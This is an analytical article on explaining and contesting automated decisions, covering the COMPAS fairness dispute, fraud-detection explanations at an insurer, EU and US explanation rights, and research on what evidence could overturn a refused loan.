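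The table covers 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of follow-up, and its figures are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Higher risk" means a medium or high score, and "reoffended" means police arrested the person for a new offence.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
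| Rated higher risk, out of those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, out of those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, out of those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sells COMPAS and now trades as equivant, rejected this in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that the reporters had ignored the different rates of reoffending and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups.

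The rates in the table depend on one another. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and $m$ the share of reoffenders rated low risk, then

$$\text{share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

If $v$ and $m$ were the same for both groups and equal to the averages for all defendants in the data, the tool would still rate 42% of Black non-reoffenders as higher risk, compared with 26% of white ones, because $p$ differs. A large part of the gap therefore follows from the difference in rearrest rates, though these rates could reflect unequal policing. *Reevaluating COMPAS* also notes that equal error rates and equal reliability of a high score are incompatible in most realistic settings.

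ProPublica replied that a higher-risk rating multiplied the odds of reoffending by 2.23 for white defendants and by only 1.61 for Black defendants. White defendants with that rating were still less likely to reoffend than Black defendants with it, as the last row of the table shows, because their odds started lower. ProPublica wrongly concluded that the white defendants were more likely to reoffend.

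ProPublica also used a regression to control for age, sex, criminal record and later offences, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk rating. The 45% applies to the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence. His predicted chance of a higher-risk rating is 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

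In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to reconstruct the formula. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales calculated from questionnaire answers. Only the two ages can lower the score, so a person with no earlier arrests and the lowest value on every subscale should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula in the guide were correct, a plot of scores against age would have a straight lower edge.

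For the general score, the edge fell by 0.056 per year of age up to about 33, by 0.032 per year up to about 50, and by 0.021 per year after that. This reasoning works even though the researchers lacked many of the inputs, because it relies on people for whom those inputs add nothing. It assumes that the data include such people at most ages, which the researchers could check for only some of the subscales. With access to the model, they could have found the curve by changing the age on one file.

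They then subtracted the age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder. The typical error of their best model was 0.506 with race as an input and 0.520 without it, so they concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. This evidence is limited because their models predicted the remainder poorly and they had no data from the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and substance abuse.

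Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published regression uses three age bands, but the criticism still partly applies. On the reconstructed curve, the age term is about 0.74 higher for a 26-year-old than for a 44-year-old, though both fall in the same band. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

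The company replied that the guide's formula was informal and that transformations of the inputs were beyond its scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) take this as a sign that age may indeed enter nonlinearly. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship with criminal history. Their own data may therefore partly explain their earlier finding that the general score depended only weakly on criminal history.

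The number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. Critics had often written that it uses 137, but the company, equivant, states in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the others concern a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the score for violent reoffending. The figures of six and 26 might be compatible if equivant counts a whole subscale as one input.

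The researchers also found defendants with long criminal records and the lowest possible score. According to the guide, nothing in the formula could offset such a record, so someone may have entered the data incorrectly or left some out. Outsiders cannot tell without the inputs and the formula. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, found an error in his own COMPAS form after a parole board had turned him down. He could not show that the error had affected his score, because that would have required running the model again with the corrected answer.

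### What fraud investigators made of explanations

Investigators can misread explanations even with full access to a model. Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018), in *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, explained single cases to the fraud team at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. To detect fraud in sick-leave insurance, the company had combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and trained them on about 40,000 policies with 49 features. Only 129 of the policies had a fraud label.

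The researchers built two dashboards. One showed the path contribution of each feature and a plot of how the score would change if only that feature varied. The other showed a few if-then rules. The software extracted these rules from the case's paths through the trees and shortened them by testing them on similar invented cases.

The path contributions, the plots and the most important rules each highlighted a different set of features. The plots were almost flat for most features because the model relied on many features together, so changing one made little difference. All three explanations may have been correct, but an investigator who asked why the model suspected a customer would have received three different answers.

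The five fraud experts who saw the results did not seem troubled by this. They found the dashboards very useful, preferred the rules, and readily trusted the explanations even when the researchers tried to provoke doubts. Data science teams at the company reacted similarly. The experts also thought the explanations showed what causes fraud, although the model had only learned correlations. Collaris and colleagues write that the dashboards made the search for possible fraud much faster, but they base this on the experts' opinions, not on a count of solved cases.

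The experts had good reason to be more sceptical. The model misclassified 27.7% of cases in tests on data the trees had not used. If this rate applied equally to honest and fraudulent policies, the model would flag about 93 of the 129 known frauds and about 11,000 other policies. Some of these would be undetected frauds, since the company estimates that up to 5% of its insurance is fraudulent. But most would belong to honest customers, and the dashboards would show reasons for suspecting them too.

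Some of the rules reflected how the company stored its data. Its systems had filled in missing values with numbers such as 9999, which made the trees' thresholds absurd. One condition for fraud was that the customer's sickness had lasted less than 50 years, which in practice only meant that the duration was on file.

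## What an explanation lets an affected person contest

Fraud investigators at an insurer get explanations from their employer, but a refused applicant usually has to rely on the law to get one. The main rules in the EU and the US entitle applicants to different things.

### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

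A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients made the decisions. A German court saw a gap in the law. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it would owe OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

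The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU 2023) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse applicants with too low a score in almost all cases. A credit agency whose scores are used this way therefore can't refer people to the lender for an explanation. But the agency can explain only the score, since the lender chose the threshold.

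### What the GDPR requires companies to explain

For such decisions, the GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what this means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy. But the information the agency gave CK suggested that her credit was very good, and explained the assessment only by saying that certain socio-demographic data had been given equal weight.

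An expert for the Vienna court thought CK needed the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU put more weight on whether a person could understand the explanation. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that let her tell which of her data the agency had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its calculation even when it is complex. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

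A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

A lender with a random forest therefore could not meet its duty by printing the applicant's path through 500 trees, even though the printout would be exact. A lender with a neural network must explain its decisions too. The words "actually applied" suggest that a readable surrogate is not enough if its output for the applicant differs from the model's. A counterfactual meets these requirements fairly well because it is short, the lender can confirm it by querying the model, and it works for any model family.

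### Rules for credit and for high-risk systems

Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also state their view and ask the lender to review the decision.

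Article 86 of the EU AI Act (*Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) applies when a company or public body bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The affected person can then obtain an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

The Act defines high-risk systems by their use, not their structure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's version of the amended Act, includes assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits and estimating the risk that someone will reoffend among the high-risk uses. The entry on credit exempts the detection of financial fraud, and the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Someone whose insurance claim a model has flagged as suspicious therefore probably can't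 use Article 86.

The right's start date is less clear. The amended Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and it does not postpone Article 86. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027; the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date. An applicant refused credit in late 2026 could argue that credit scoring is already on the high-risk list. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The lender's argument seems stronger because the list takes effect through those rules. Even after that date, the Act will cover older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

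In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, but the official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For scoring systems, the commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons. For example, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same applicant different reasons and both comply.

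| Rule | Factors used | Logic | Change that would have altered the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Yes, the personal data used | Yes, the procedure and principles applied | Courts may accept this as an explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive | Not separately | Yes | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The system's role in the procedure | Not mentioned |
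| US Regulation B | Yes, the principal reasons | No | No |

None of these rules distinguishes between model families.

### Four levels of error

A person who understands a refusal may still be unable to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by the lender's own standards. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability that someone with features $x$ repays, and let $\hat p$ be the model's estimate. The lender approves applicants whose estimate exceeds a threshold $\tau$, but it has only the recorded features $\tilde x$, which may contain mistakes. The researchers distinguish four levels, starting with the strongest ground for an appeal:

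- **Normative contestability.** The decision does not match the real outcome, for example because the lender refused someone who would have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability.** The decision does not match what the person's true features justify. The lender refused someone although $p(x)>\tau$.
- **Somewhere contestability.** The model makes a wrong decision about some possible applicant with similar features.
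- **Somewhere inaccuracy.** The model's estimate is wrong for some possible applicant with similar features, though the decision may still be right.

A decision can be epistemically right but normatively wrong. If 60% of people with a certain file repay and the lender requires 75%, refusing them follows the lender's policy, even though most of them would have repaid.

### Why explanations reveal only nearby errors

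An explanation can look wrong to someone who knows about lending. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three rules of thumb an applicant might rely on: very similar people should get the same decision, a higher income should not lower the estimated chance of repayment, and certain facts are enough to justify a decision. They assume that whichever rule the applicant uses is correct in the case at hand, and ask what follows if an explanation conflicts with it.

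The example has one feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which could be an income index. The true probability of repayment equals $x$, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2-2x$ when it is above, so the model approves people with $x$ between 0.25 and 0.75, when it should approve everyone with $x$ above 0.5.

A model refuses a loan to an applicant whose true chance of repayment is 20%, but a counterfactual shows that it would approve someone whose chance is 26%. The two are so similar that they should get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them. It is wrong about the second person, because a 26% chance of repayment is too low to justify a loan. The applicant has found a real error, but correcting it would not get her the loan.

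LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If its linear model gives income a negative coefficient where a higher income should help, the estimates of the lender's model are wrong somewhere nearby. This follows only if the linear model's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the income term. Otherwise, the negative sign may come from the poor fit. Even with a perfect fit, every nearby decision can be right. The paper shows this for an approved applicant, and it also holds for a refused one. Suppose the lender's model gives an estimate that falls from 0.4 to 0.2 as $x$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4. For an applicant at 0.3, LIME's slope has the wrong sign, but the lender's estimate and the refusal are both right.

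An anchor is an approximate sufficient reason, a condition under which the model almost always makes the same decision. In the paper's example, the model approves someone at 0.55, and the anchor is "between 0.25 and 0.75". A loan officer who knows that nobody below 0.5 should get a loan can conclude that the model is wrong about someone at 0.49, but its approval of the person at 0.55 is correct.

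The applicant at 0.20 does not know which of the two conflicting decisions is wrong. If she could show that the lender was right to approve the person at 0.26, the rule about similar people would imply that she should be approved too. A rule about sufficient facts can be even more direct. If everyone whose savings secure the whole loan should be approved, and she has such savings, then the refusal is wrong whatever the anchor is. This does not arise in the paper's example because the person at 0.55 does not meet the loan officer's condition. The claim that explanations combined with sound intuitions reveal only nearby errors is therefore slightly too strong, although in the savings case the applicant's rule proves the error without the explanation.

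The researchers also found such conflicts in the German credit data. A deep decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The tree was a poor model, classifying about 68% of test cases correctly when approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. Its low accuracy is a good reason to distrust it, but doesn't show that this applicant would have repaid. The researchers also chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, so the example doesn't show how common such conflicts are.

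### Three kinds of evidence that could reverse a refusal

**Conflicting predictions from equally good models.** Training a model involves choices that nobody has a good reason to make one way rather than another, such as the random seed. Suppose that a lender repeats its training 100 times with different choices of this kind, and that all the resulting models perform about equally well. For one applicant, 70 models refuse the loan and 30 approve it. If refusal is the right decision, 30% of the models are wrong, and if approval is right, 70% are. In general, if a share $a$ of the models approves, then

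$$\Pr(\text{a randomly chosen model is wrong about this applicant})\ge\min(a,\,1-a).$$

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that lenders should tell applicants how much such models disagree about their case. The lender must choose the models at random, without looking at the applicant's file, because it could otherwise pick ones that agree. The votes of the trees in a single forest can't replace this sample, since one tree usually predicts less well than the whole forest.

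Such conflicts may be common. In Thackshanaramana's comparison, all five models agreed on only about two-thirds of test cases, though their accuracy may have differed. But a conflict is weak evidence that a particular refusal was wrong. The bound concerns how the lender chooses a model, and the 70 refusals may well support refusing. Even a 50–50 split shows only that the lender had no good basis for its decision, not that approval would have been right. Agreement doesn't prove a decision right either, because models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

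The reason the models disagree also matters. Estimates of 74% and 76% on either side of a 75% threshold mean that the applicant is a borderline case. Estimates of 40% and 95% mean that the data contain little information about people like her, which is a much better reason for a person to review her file.

**Wrong input values.** Suppose the lender's file contains two missed payments that belong to someone else with the same name. The applicant proves that she has never missed one, and the lender's own model approves the corrected file. To uphold the refusal, the lender would have to argue that its model is unreliable. A wrong input is the strongest of the three grounds, but the applicant has to see her file and someone has to rerun the model. Without a rerun, Glenn Rodríguez could not show that the error in his COMPAS form mattered. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be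 able to try a limited number of alternative inputs.

**Overlooked facts.** Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her low income, but she has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The model has no input for future income, so its decision may be right given the features it uses but wrong once the lender considers the contract. The researchers support this ground for contesting a decision with a theorem that perfect estimates based on more features lead, on average, to no more wrong decisions than perfect estimates based on fewer.

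As stated, the theorem holds for a threshold of 50% but not for every other threshold. Suppose that a lender requires a 75% chance of repayment and that every applicant's known features imply an 80% chance. The lender approves everyone, and 20% of its decisions turn out wrong. A new fact then divides the applicants into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 70%. The lender now refuses the second group, so it is wrong about the 10% of the first group who default and the 70% of the second who would have repaid, or 40% of all applicants. A 75% threshold makes sense if a default costs the lender three times as much as losing a good customer. Counted in lost good customers, the new fact then lowers the average cost per applicant from 0.60 to 0.50. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims on average, but it can lead to more refusals of people who would have repaid.

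An applicant will also tend to submit only facts that help her, whereas the theorem assumes the lender has the same information about everyone. Usually no model includes the new fact, so a person has to judge how much it matters. The researchers expect this to lead to negotiation.

All three kinds of evidence work for both forests and neural networks, because none requires tracing the model's internal steps. They are harder to use with clustering. If a lender assigns customers to groups with k-means, a customer can correct her file and ask for a new assignment. But without labels, she can't show that another clustering was equally accurate.

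Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to this evidence. In their view, the right to state one's view would cover overlooked facts, and the right to an explanation could include test queries and figures on how far models disagree. The CJEU has confirmed that people can check the data about them and has accepted information about how changed data would alter the result, but it has not required companies to train alternative models or open their own to queries.

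### Starting a review and reversing a decision

Evidence too weak to reverse a refusal may still justify reviewing it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish two standards. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, and the overturn standard if it is strong enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard.

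By that standard, a model that refuses a loan of 1,344 marks but approves one of 1,382 might well deserve a review. Disagreement among equally good models could also trigger a review, which seems better than using it to reverse decisions automatically. But most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that reviewed every refusal with an error nearby might have to review almost all of them.

Counterfactuals are more powerful in cases of discrimination. Suppose a model would have approved a refused applicant if her recorded ethnicity alone had been different. She doesn't need to show which of the two decisions predicts repayment better, because the lender is not allowed to use ethnicity at all. Huang and Grote argue that one such counterfactual can be enough to contest a decision. This limits Freiesleben and colleagues' conclusion to appeals about accuracy but does not contradict it, because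 they deliberately leave ethical grounds aside.

An affected person may not be given the counterfactual they need to contest a decision. Huang and Grote imagine an applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Both statements are true, but an employer that wants to avoid a complaint can report just the one about experience. A counterfactual may also need to change several characteristics at once. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her sex or only her race were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Two such yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations of changes to test, and five give 31.

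In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Such diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. His diagnosis is an overlooked fact in Freiesleben and colleagues' sense. If he knows enough medicine to see the connection, the counterfactual shows him which fact to bring up, though it doesn't prove the prediction wrong.

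Explanations are much less useful for finding data errors. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a mortgage applicant, a counterfactual will reveal the mistake only if it includes that ratio. Showing the applicant her file is simpler and more reliable.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose several queries themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. The number of queries has to be limited, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The proposal is similar to the test queries that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Neither paper tests its proposal with real applicants.

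### Whether explanations help people notice mistakes

Experiments with other tasks give some reason for doubt. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models made identical predictions from either two or eight features, and participants saw either the full calculation or only the result. People who saw the calculation for a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

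In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of beer and book reviews or answer law school admission test questions with an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were. The assistant improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the assistant's answer whether it was right or wrong, much as the fraud experts at Achmea readily trusted their dashboards.

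These results are good evidence against relying on a lender's reviewer to catch errors by reading an explanation. They are weaker evidence about applicants, because the participants judged apartments, reviews and test questions, not decisions about themselves. A refused applicant knows whether she missed two payments, so she may spot a mistake in her file that a stranger would overlook.
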